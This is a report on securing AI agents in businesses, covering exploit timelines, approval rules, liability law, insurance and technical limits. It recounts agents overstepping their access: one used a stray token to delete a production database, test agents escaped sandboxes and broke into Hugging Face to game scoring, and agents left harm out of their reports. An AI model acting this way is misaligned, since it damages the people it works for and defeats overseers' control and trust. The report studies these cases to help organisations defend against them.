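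The ten-hour figure is the hardest to trace. Synack (2026) doesn't mention it in announcing its report, and Help Net Security's summary gives only "hours". Synack analysed more than 11,000 flaws in its customers' systems. Such data can show how fast customers repair flaws, but not when criminals first use them, so a figure in hours must come from another source. Public trackers such as Zero Day Clock produce such figures. Zero Day Clock measures the time from a flaw's publication to the first working exploit from any of its sources, and counts every zero-day as zero hours in its median. It is unknown whether Synack used such a tracker.

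The choice of method can change the result more than several years do. For 2018, Zero Day Clock has a median of 771 days (Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*), while Google has a mean of 63 days (Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*).

The estimates all show attackers getting faster. Google's mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024 and minus seven in 2025. Rapid7's median fell from 8.5 days to five within a year, and VulnCheck's from 120 days to 80. Most of Google's decline happened before attackers had capable AI agents, so AI can't be the main cause. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. But the cases from the autumn of 2026 suggest that AI will shorten the times further.

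All of these figures leave out the flaws that nobody exploits, which are the great majority, so a company that learns of a new vulnerability should not expect an attack in five days. But it may have only a few days to act if attackers do exploit the flaw, and it usually can't tell in advance which flaws they will exploit.

### Flaws in agent products

Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. Of the 2026 vulnerabilities, 782, or about half, were in frameworks that coordinate agents and connect them to tools. Another 212 were in the software that runs the models. Nearly a quarter of those 212 involved an interface that required no login or a weakness that could let attackers reach systems behind a company's firewall.

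A flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents, became public in 2025 as CVE-2025-3248. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, attackers used the flaw in an automated operation to extort money from database owners. Victims could be attacked even if they had never given an agent a bad instruction. By contrast, attackers could exploit the flaws in AWS's coding plugins only after a user had trusted a malicious project.

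So far, attackers have used only a handful of the flaws in AI software, and as of September Google had not seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure. The attack on MONAI Label may be the first, if a tool for labelling images counts as infrastructure. Attackers still mostly target other software. Content management systems, which companies use to run their websites, account for a third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list, so a company that worries about its agent platform but neglects its website has its priorities wrong.

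But an agent platform can be a more valuable target than a website because of what it stores. Suppose the company with the failed billing job keeps the tokens for its invoice database, payment service and email on one platform. A single flaw could give an attacker all three, and the engineer's approval step wouldn't stop the attacker from using them. If the tokens are read-only, the attacker could still steal data but couldn't delete invoices or charge customers. This is a reason to limit an agent's permissions even if the agent never makes a mistake.

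The number of flaws also makes it harder to adopt new agent products quickly. When a popular framework needs a security update every few weeks, someone has to install each update and check that the agents still work. A company without the staff for that may reasonably decide to connect fewer systems.

### Agents that use flaws on their own

The PocketOS agent ran into an obstacle, found a powerful token in an unrelated file, and used it. A more capable agent might not need a token, because it could discover a flaw in the system that was blocking it. Permissions protect a company only as long as the software enforces them correctly, and a vulnerability is often a flaw in that enforcement.

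Amazon's report shows that agents have the necessary ability, at least against weakly defended software. A researcher who has studied Cairn, the tool behind the attack, told Greig that it has no internal structure for cyber security and can solve other kinds of problems. A company might use similar software to coordinate agents on ordinary work.

The university agents were following an attacker's orders, but in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test would be scored. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, calls it the first time that OpenAI's models escaped their instructions and covered their tracks, and adds that California has sued OpenAI over the incident.

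Those agents were taking a test of hacking ability, so the break-in is weak evidence of how often an agent that repairs invoices would do anything similar. The accidents Wang and colleagues describe mostly had simpler causes, such as acting on the wrong database. Still, a company can't rule out a break-in by checking only its agent's permissions, because a vulnerability can let the agent do things those permissions don't allow. The company also has to check which other systems the agent can connect to and how well they are patched. An old internal server may have seemed safe because outsiders couldn't reach it, but it is less safe if an agent can connect to it.

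### Does waiting for approval leave systems unpatched?

Sivesind (2026) argues in *Why Time Is Your Biggest Vulnerability in the AI Era* that an organisation that takes days to approve emergency changes is "operating behind an already open door". John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in a Google statement quoted by Mancini that defenders will have to "embrace agentic defense" instead of relying on manual effort to keep up. There are commercial interests behind both statements, since Sivesind was writing about a Synack report that recommends the kind of continuous testing Synack offers, and Google sells a service that patches software automatically. Their reasoning still deserves an answer, because making every change wait can also do harm.

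The harm done by waiting for approval depends on how long the wait lasts. Suppose the billing company uses remote access software that has a flaw like BeyondTrust's. The patch and the advisory come out at 9 a.m. on Monday. An agent takes four hours to find the affected servers and test the patch in staging. An engineer approves it eight hours later, and it is installed by 9 p.m. If the first attacks come four days after disclosure, at 9 a.m. on Friday, the patch is in place 84 hours before them. Without the approval step, it would be in place 92 hours before them.

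Suppose a committee has to approve every change, meets once a week, and has just met when the patch comes out. The company waits until the following Monday and is exposed for three days while attackers use the flaw. In the BeyondTrust case, five more groups joined the attacks during those three days. So Sivesind is right about approvals that take many days, but an approval within eight hours would have made no difference here. Removing an eight-hour approval would also do little to shorten the average repair time, because eight hours is less than 1% of the 38 days that Synack's customers needed.

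Some flaws give firms less time to respond. Attackers were already using the PaperCut flaws when they became public, so each hour of waiting carried some risk. Four days after disclosure, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and in one of them the attackers had administrator control of the network within minutes.

Installing a patch untested is also risky, because a patch changes production and can break it. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment for the nearly six hours its store was down in March. The two risks can be compared using rough numbers, all invented except Google's one in 431. Suppose a break-in would cost the billing company $2 million and a bad patch would cost it $50,000. Suppose also that one patch in 50 breaks something, and that the 12 hours of testing and review catch half of those. Waiting then prevents a $50,000 loss for one patch in 100, which saves an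 average of $500 per patch.

The risk of waiting depends on the flaw. For an ordinary new flaw, the company could assume a one in 431 chance that attackers will exploit it, and that if they do, they will certainly hit this company at a random time in the first 30 days. A 12-hour wait covers a sixtieth of that period. For a flaw that attackers are already using, it could assume that they break into 1% of the exposed companies every day.

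| | Ordinary new flaw | Flaw already under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in during the 12 hours | About 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Average cost of waiting | $77 | $10,000 |
| Average saving from testing and review | $500 | $500 |

On these numbers, the company should wait in the first case and patch at once in the second, unless a bad patch would cost more than $1 million, as it might at a hospital or a stock exchange. The company could also take the server off the internet while it tests the patch, or install the patch on one server first. Either would reduce the risk from attackers without risking the whole service on an untested change, though disconnecting a server that customers need also causes an outage.

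Approving changes more quickly would not have protected the universities that ran MONAI Label, because its flaw had no patch. In such cases, it is more important to limit what an attacker can reach from the first server they control, and to notice them early.

Installing updates the moment they appear is also risky. For eight hours, the newest version of Cline's tool was one that an intruder had published, and an agent that installed every update immediately would have installed it. Waiting would have avoided this, but it also leaves a company exposed to flaws that attackers are already using. One compromise is to delay routine updates and install only urgent security fixes sooner.

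The need to patch quickly is a reason to let an agent install tested patches from known suppliers, but not to let it delete invoices or change access permissions. Even permission to install patches gives an agent a lot of power, because an agent that can patch every server can change every server. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, a dishonest employee used a patching agent to delete the firewall's logs.

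## Who is answerable for what an agent does?

An AI agent isn't a legal person and owns nothing, so no court can fine it or order it to pay damages. When an agent deletes a company's invoices or firewall logs, the company that ran it is usually answerable for the damage, sometimes together with the supplier that built it. Many organisations therefore want a named person to be responsible for an agent before anything goes wrong. Some rules require this, and without a named person a company may struggle to show a regulator, an auditor or a customer that anyone was in control.

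In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had said he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's rules did not allow. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but the same argument would probably also fail for a company that gave its agent the power to delete data.

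### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal duty of human oversight, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the provider of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

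- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance, so human-on-the-loop monitoring may be enough for some systems. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

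The Act mainly defines high-risk systems by their purpose. Annex III lists areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education. Annex I concerns AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

Most internal software agents fall outside both lists. The agent in the billing example could charge 31,000 customers twice and still not count as high-risk, but the same model would count if the company used it to rank job applicants. An agent that helps run an electricity network is high-risk if it serves as a safety component. However, the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cyber security, so an agent that only installs patches is presumably excluded.

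Even the systems on these lists do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A company that restricts its agents today may be preparing for these rules, but Article 14 does not yet require those restrictions.

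Other laws apply regardless of the agent's risk class under the AI Act. For example, the EU's data protection regulation requires companies to secure personal data and to be able to restore access to it after an incident. A company whose agent wipes its customer records has to answer for that under the regulation.

### Separation of duties

Older rules on financial reporting and card payments affect ordinary software agents more directly. They rely on separation of duties, dividing a process so that nobody can complete it alone. An employee who can both enter and approve a payment can steal money, and one who can both write and release software can change what it does without anyone noticing.

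The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company certify that they are responsible for its internal controls. Management must assess every year whether the controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor also reports on them. A company's accounts depend on its software, so auditors look at who can change that software and who approves the changes, although the Act has no rule about who may release code.

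Suppose the billing company is listed on a US stock exchange. Its agent writes, tests and releases a fix to the import program without anyone else seeing the code. If the fix drops valid invoices, the company reports too little revenue. The finance chief has signed a statement about the controls, but she would have trouble showing an auditor that they worked.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies and banks impose by contract on businesses that handle card data, is more specific. Version 4 requires documented approval and testing of changes to production, and a way to return to a secure state if a change fails. It also requires separate roles for production and pre-production work, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. When people review code by hand, the reviewer must be someone other than its author. Small teams can share roles if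 they add other procedures that keep people accountable.

If a company requires someone other than the author to review code, it is not obvious who counts as the author when an agent writes it. If the agent does, the engineer who asked for the change could review it. A dishonest engineer could then tell the agent to write something harmful and approve it herself. The rule serves its purpose better if the company treats the engineer as the author and asks a colleague to review the code.

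A company might instead divide the work between two agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate roles, such as one agent that reads and another that acts. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and they also want a person's approval when the stakes are high. Requiring a person seems sensible, because two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, and one administrator may control both. An agent that writes a change but cannot release it raises fewer problems, provided that somebody else actually decides whether to release it.

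### Official guidance written for agents

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry (MDDI)'s announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. In a later parliamentary answer, MDDI said that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should choose in advance the checkpoints at which an agent needs approval.

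The framework also recommends automated monitoring and audits of whether the approvals work, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. An updated version adds case studies. In one, described in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, an agent may not take severe, hard-to-reverse actions at all, such as changing permissions. Another concerns CodeBuddy, a Tencent agent that can write, test and deploy code, a combination that conflicts with separation of duties.

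Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from someone else. The parliamentary question also asked what would lead the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors.

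The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives the most detailed advice on approval. The agencies recommend that a person approve high-impact actions beforehand, and that requests to delete logs be quarantined until someone has reviewed them. Quarantining and reviewing these requests would have stopped the dishonest employee in the agencies' own example. They also tell organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. Otherwise, when several agents together approve a wrong payment, it may be impossible to tell which agent, or whose design decision, caused the error. The agencies include a disclaimer that the guidance is general and should not be treated as legal advice.

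NIST has focused more on identity than on approval. Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* describes a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents, as well as listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued NIST's series on agent identity in October 2026. That month NIST also joined two US security agencies in publishing ten voluntary practices for dealing with incidents caused by rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

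NIST's older rules on change control generally require US federal agencies to review and approve changes to all but their least sensitive systems, with no exception for changes written by software. None of this guidance is binding on private companies by itself, but it could still matter in court, because a company that ignored published warnings would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. Customers can also write the same requirements into their contracts.

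### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he objects to.

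The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, after removing safeguards and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped, and realised what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. The attorney general says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

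No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports about the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

Part of the dispute is whether an agent's surprising behaviour excuses the company that runs it. Bonta argues that OpenAI should have contained its models precisely because it knew they behaved unpredictably. OpenAI's reply may help his case, because a danger that every major lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. OpenAI might still help its own case by showing that its precautions were no worse than its competitors'.

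The case is a poor guide to what would happen to the billing company, because OpenAI was testing experimental models with strong hacking abilities and the victim was an outside company. If an ordinary agent deletes invoices, customers are more likely to sue for breach of contract or negligence, if anyone sues at all. But the argument about foreseeability could also apply to the billing company. A company that gives an agent a token with unrestricted access after reading about PocketOS can hardly claim that a deletion was unforeseeable.

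### Insurers and AI losses

Insurance may not cover losses caused by an AI agent, which gives companies a commercial reason for caution. Executives and analysts told Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies. Open questions include whether an autonomous AI system fits a policy's definition of an attacker and who is liable for what it does.

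*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with the PocketOS deletion. Nobody attacked the company, and its own agent used a valid token. An insurance policy that pays only after an attack might therefore not cover the loss, while one that also covers system failures might. Business interruption losses may fall under either cyber or property insurance, according to Jones Day's *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026).

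General liability insurance, which covers injury and damage to others, is also changing. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise out of generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). The definition of generative AI in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes systems that can create code, so it would presumably include an agent that writes scripts.

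These exclusions probably matter less than they seem to for a deleted database, because standard US general liability policies already don't treat electronic data as tangible property. An exclusion from the insurer Berkley could matter more to managers, because it applies to policies that protect directors and professionals against claims about their decisions. Carrier Management reports that the exclusion applies to claims over both the use of AI and a company's AI procedures, so an executive who approves an agent could have no insurance against a claim over that decision.

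It isn't known how many companies have lost cover. In an interview with Claims Journal that Carrier Management republished in July, a lawyer expected insurers to adopt exclusions quickly, but nobody had reliable figures. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Seven insurers made more than 60% of the requests to regulators to use such exclusions, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, but an insurer with permission doesn't have to use them. Some insurers, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell cover for AI risks such as models that perform badly or produce false output.

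Human approval of an agent's actions may do little to restore insurance cover. The standard exclusions apply to losses arising out of generative AI, and the published descriptions include no exception for actions that a person approved. An insurer could still consider a company's approval rules when deciding whether to offer a policy and at what price.

### The approver who only takes the blame

A named approver can protect a company without making its agent any safer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Amazon's dispute over Kiro shows how this could happen. Amazon called the outage user error and blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions, but according to the Financial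 Times, nobody had required a second person's approval. Someone above the engineer had presumably accepted both the broad permissions and the lack of a second approval.

The usual reply is that a person can be answerable for an action only if she had the time and information to judge it and the power to refuse. These conditions are easy to check. An engineer who receives 240 requests in an eight-hour shift has at most two minutes for each. If the billing agent shows her a script but not the number of invoices it will delete, she lacks the figure that would reveal the mistake. If her manager expects the remaining 17,000 customers to be billed by morning whatever she finds, she has no real power to refuse.

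European law only partly answers this objection. Article 14 covers information and the ability to stop a system, and Article 26 requires companies to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither sets a minimum time for a decision. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities. Singapore's advice to audit approvals is useful because an audit could show that an approver has never refused anything or never had time to read the requests.

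A company can make one person answerable for the permissions an agent holds and another for each decision to use them, so responsibility doesn't have to rest entirely on whoever clicks "approve". An engineer who approves the deletion of 1,300 invoices because the agent's summary listed only 400 may have done her job properly. The manager who let the agent hold a token that can delete invoices would bear more responsibility.

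## Which technical limits contain an agent's mistakes?

A technical limit is a restriction that software outside the model enforces, such as a database that rejects every deletion request from the agent's account. It works the same way whether the agent has misread its task, is following instructions hidden in a log, or is obeying a dishonest employee. Each limit stops only some failures, so a company needs several.

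### Why a missing permission is stronger than an instruction

A written rule influences a model's output but can't guarantee compliance, as the accidents at PocketOS and Replit showed. If an agent follows the instruction "never delete invoices" in 999 of every 1,000 runs in which deleting something looks like the easiest solution, it will delete invoices about five times in 5,000 such runs. If the agent's token doesn't permit deleting invoices, the database will reject each of those attempts.

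The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions, the standing rules a developer sets for the model, to achieve their objectives. Instructions are still useful for rules that permissions can't easily express. A permission can block all deletions, but it can't distinguish a duplicate invoice from a valid one for a customer's second subscription.

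An agent with strictly limited access may get around a missing permission by exploiting a vulnerability or by finding what NIST calls "orphaned credentials", which are keys that nobody looks after any more. A company therefore has to consider every token the agent can reach, not just the one it issued to the agent.

### Read-only access and narrow permissions

Six of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents read-only access. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems, files bug reports and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. Read-only access prevents the agent from deleting or altering data, but an engineer has to make the repair, perhaps at night. It also does little to protect confidential data, since an agent needs only read access to leak it. In the survey, 69% of systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

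An agent that has to change something needs a narrower permission than "write". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limiting access to the exact resources, operations and period that a task requires. The agent in the billing example might be allowed to mark invoices as void, in one database, for one hour. Someone has to work out these permissions in advance, and if they are too narrow, the agent gets stuck halfway through the repair.

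The agencies also want systems to check permissions at every request. In one of their scenarios, a system checks a customer support agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker who controls one of the agent's components can then use account functions that should have required a new check.

One of the interviewed teams built its own interface between the agent and the production tools. The agent can use only the functions the team chose to include, and it cannot see the details of the production system. The billing company could build a similar interface with a function that voids an invoice only if a matching one remains active. But engineers have to write, test and maintain the interface, and a bug in it affects every agent that uses it.

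Another team gives its agent the same access as the employee using it, which should stop employees from exceeding their roles. But the team told Pan and colleagues that agents can bypass this limit when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

The teams said they put the quality of the agent's work ahead of security. They may have had limits they didn't mention, since these interviews were not a security audit.

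### Railway's four kinds of access

Railway, which hosted the database that PocketOS lost in April, offers four kinds of access to its API. Railway's *Public API* describes them as follows. (OAuth is a standard way for a user to grant an app limited access without giving it a password.)

| Kind of access | What it reaches | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can access | Personal scripts |
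| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | A team's shared automation |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Releases of a single service |
| OAuth | Whatever the user approves | Apps acting for a user |

The PocketOS agent found an account token, the kind with the broadest access. After the incident, Abdelwahab wrote that Railway would reconsider the design to make clear to users how much access each token gives. As of December 2026, a customer still gets an account token by selecting "No workspace" from a menu. This option gives access to all workspaces, but someone in a hurry could easily think it gives less access.

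Workspace tokens also grant more access than they appear to. Administrators on some of Railway's larger contracts can restrict which projects each colleague sees, but Railway's *Access groups* warns that workspace tokens bypass these restrictions. Railway advises customers to treat such a token as equivalent to administrator access.

The three tokens differ only in where they work. A project token for staging would keep an agent out of production, but one for production can presumably still delete the production database. None is limited to a single job such as managing web domains. OAuth is more flexible, because an app can request access as a viewer, member or administrator, and the user picks the projects it may reach. An agent that only investigates problems could work with viewer access.

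Railway instructs AI agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job. But on the same page, it recommends that a coding agent on a user's computer work through Railway's command-line program, signed in as the user. This is convenient, but it probably lets the agent access everything the user can.

### Short-lived tokens and separate identities

A forgotten token is dangerous as long as it remains valid. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is finished. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, and its connection service for agents uses short-lived tokens that nobody has to store in a file. If the token in PocketOS's file had expired, the agent could not have used it.

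Expiry doesn't prevent mistakes the agent makes while its token is valid, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Long jobs also need a way to renew their access, often a second, longer-lived token that the company has to protect as well. Short-lived tokens can also be slower to cancel. An ordinary Railway API token stops working as soon as the customer deletes it, but tokens issued under an OAuth grant can keep working for up to an hour after the customer withdraws the grant.

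Giving each agent its own identity avoids the problems of shared accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest keeping a register of agents, each with its own cryptographic key, and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it. The company then has to keep checking the register against the agents that are running. A separate identity doesn't prevent a wrong deletion, or help if the agent picks up an engineer's token.

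### Isolated environments and staging

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files a program can open and which other computers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic says both restrictions are necessary. If the agent can contact any server, an attacker who hijacks it can send out secret keys. If it can open any file, it can easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

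Network restrictions are hard to get right because most agents need some network access. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that a sandbox with any outside connection can still leak whatever the agent can read. In one set-up it describes, the agent's file tools and connectors run outside the sandbox. If a task involves changing production, the sandbox has to let the agent reach it, and only the agent's permissions then limit what it can do there.

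Sandboxes can also fail. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several cases from that summer in which models under test gained access they were not supposed to have. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their sandbox, then broke into Hugging Face. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found an internet connection that its testers had not intended to provide and looked up answers on GitHub. Anthropic disclosed three incidents, one of which had gone unnoticed for months, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems.

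The Hugging Face break-in and the other cases are weak evidence of how ordinary business agents behave. But AI companies with specialist staff had left openings they didn't know about, and an ordinary company could easily do the same.

A staging environment protects production in a similar way, provided it has its own credentials. Three of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed use sandboxes or simulated environments. One team's agent rewrites old code in a copy of the system, and the changes reach the real code only after software has verified them. This suits programming because automated tests can catch many errors. An agent that negotiates with suppliers would be much harder to test in a copy.

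Railway also lets customers separate staging from production, and administrators can hide a restricted environment's settings and logs from other members. However, an account token works in every environment its owner can access, so leaving one in a file the agent can read could undo the separation.

### Staged changes, delayed deletion and backups

Some limits let the agent make a mistake but leave time to correct it. Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project, such as a new setting or the removal of a database, and lists them for the customer. The changes take effect only after the customer approves them, and the customer can discard any of them first. This helps only if someone reads the list properly and the agent has no way around the review. The PocketOS agent bypassed the review by sending its command straight to the API.

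Railway closed part of that gap within days. According to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, the dashboard's 48-hour delay now also covers volume deletions sent to the API. Railway now delays deleting a volume's backups too.

This delay works no matter which token the agent has found or why it deletes the data. It causes little inconvenience, though a customer who has to erase personal data promptly would need to allow for the two extra days. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. A company closed at weekends might not notice such a deletion until Monday, after the 48 hours had run out.

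The delay also doesn't apply when an agent connects to a database inside the volume and deletes rows, because this sends no deletion request to Railway's API. Neither the Replit agent's deletion of customer records nor the billing agent's faulty script would have triggered it. Developers can make such deletions reversible by having their own software mark a record as deleted and erase it later, but this takes extra work in every program that uses the records.

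Otherwise, the company needs backups. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days, depending on which schedules the customer chooses. If an agent corrupts some invoices and nobody notices for ten days, a company with only daily backups has no clean copy left. If the company makes a backup at midnight and an agent deletes the database at 4 p.m., the company loses 16 hours of bookings.

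Backups should also be stored where the agent's tokens don't work. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and it is unclear whether the new delay covers wiping. Customers can restore these backups only into the same project and environment. Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site, but a company needs Railway's help to recover from them. A company can avoid this by keeping a copy with a different provider, under credentials the agent can't reach. It then has to pay for that copy, protect it and regularly test restoring from it.

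### Spending and rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests a program can send in a given time, which helps when an agent gets stuck in a loop. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about agents that respond to outages, told TechTarget that an agent can make a wrong decision and then worsen the problem with further actions based on it. A limit on attempts would interrupt those actions.

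Rate limits don't stop a single harmful command. Railway allows customers on its Pro plan 10,000 API requests an hour, and the PocketOS agent needed only one to delete the volume. A limit on the effects of a request would be more useful. If the billing company lets an agent delete no more than 500 invoices a night, the faulty script that would delete 1,300 can't finish. The system has to count the invoices before deleting any, though, or the script will delete 500 before the limit stops it. And on a night with 600 real duplicates, an engineer has to step in.

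Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed set hard limits on the number of steps or model calls, mainly to keep response times down. These limits also stop runaway agents, but they may interrupt a repair halfway through.

Spending limits can cause outages. According to Railway's *Cost Control*, Railway takes all of a customer's services offline when their computing costs reach a hard limit. An agent that starts too many servers by mistake could therefore use up the budget and bring down the customer's website. Railway's built-in agent has a separate spending limit, and reaching it shuts down only the agent. Customers can raise this limit but can't remove it.

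A spending alert is less disruptive than a hard limit, but it leaves the agent running. OpenAI offers its customers both, and warns that spending can slightly exceed the hard limit because it doesn't take effect instantly.

### Logs and a way to stop the agent

Logs help a company discover and repair mistakes, though they don't prevent them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to the logs, and comparing agents' reports with system records. The comparison is sensible because the agents in Wang and colleagues' tests often left harm out of their final messages. Isolation would have prevented the patching agent in the agencies' example from deleting the firewall's logs.

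Agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that the relevant line is hard to find. An agent's tools may also act outside the system that records its behaviour. For example, if an agent uses a payment service to issue refunds, its log may show the request, but only the payment service has a record of which customers received money.

To stop an agent, a company can revoke its token, disable its identity or cut its network connection. This is useful when the harm builds up gradually. Suppose an agent restarts a billing job from the beginning, and the job would charge 31,000 customers a second time, evenly spread over an hour. If an engineer stops it after six minutes, only 3,100 people pay twice. But she has to stop the billing job itself, because revoking the agent's token might not affect a job that the agent has already started.

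The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for any engineer to react. Software can automatically pause an agent that does something unusual, but it will sometimes pause one doing legitimate work, perhaps during an outage.

### Where the PocketOS chain could have broken

Several of these limits could have interrupted the events at PocketOS, each at a different point.

| What happened | What could have prevented or contained it |
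|---|---|
| The agent met a credential problem in staging and decided to delete a volume | No technical limit controls what an agent decides |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | A sandbox that blocks access to that file |
| The token still worked | A token that expires after the job |
| The token gave access to production | A project token limited to staging |
| The API deleted the volume immediately | Delayed deletion |
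| The backups seemed to have gone too | A recent copy under separate credentials |

Besides giving the agent its own staging token, PocketOS would have had to restrict or remove the other token that the agent found and used. The 48-hour delay is the most dependable limit in this case because it works even if the customer doesn't know about every token. But only Railway could add it, so a company's safety depends partly on how its suppliers design their products.

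The right limit is easy to pick after an accident, but the next agent might delete rows instead of a volume. The delay would then be useless, though the separate backup would help as much as before. This is a good reason to follow the agencies' advice to have several overlapping limits, even though each one adds cost.

### Do tight limits make agents useless?

Read-only access also prevents an agent from making repairs, so a billing agent with a read-only token has to leave the duplicate invoices to an engineer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept this loss of efficiency, and tell organisations to prioritise reversibility and containing risk. If companies also followed the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, they would not let an agent repair invoices at all.

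But some limits let a company give its agents more freedom. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% when its own staff used Claude Code, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions inside the sandbox. The figure comes from the product's maker and measures interruptions, not accidents. But the reasoning is sound, since an agent that can only damage a disposable copy doesn't need approval for each command. Among the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, only one let its agent explore without a fixed workflow, and it did so only in sandboxes, with rigorous automated checks on the result.

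Delayed deletion also limits the damage from mistakes. If a company can restore a volume for two days after deletion, it can let an agent delete old test volumes by itself. The agencies also recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them. The billing agent could investigate with a read-only token, then receive a second token, valid for ten minutes, to make the repair once it is ready.

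The objection to access limits is strongest for tasks that nobody can describe in advance. An agent investigating an unfamiliar outage may need a system that no one anticipated, and an engineer woken at 3 a.m. to grant that access may give the agent access to everything. People are more likely to bypass limits that take too long to adjust. A clear menu of access tokens may therefore prevent more accidents than a stricter policy that engineers ignore.

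### Harms that technical limits leave

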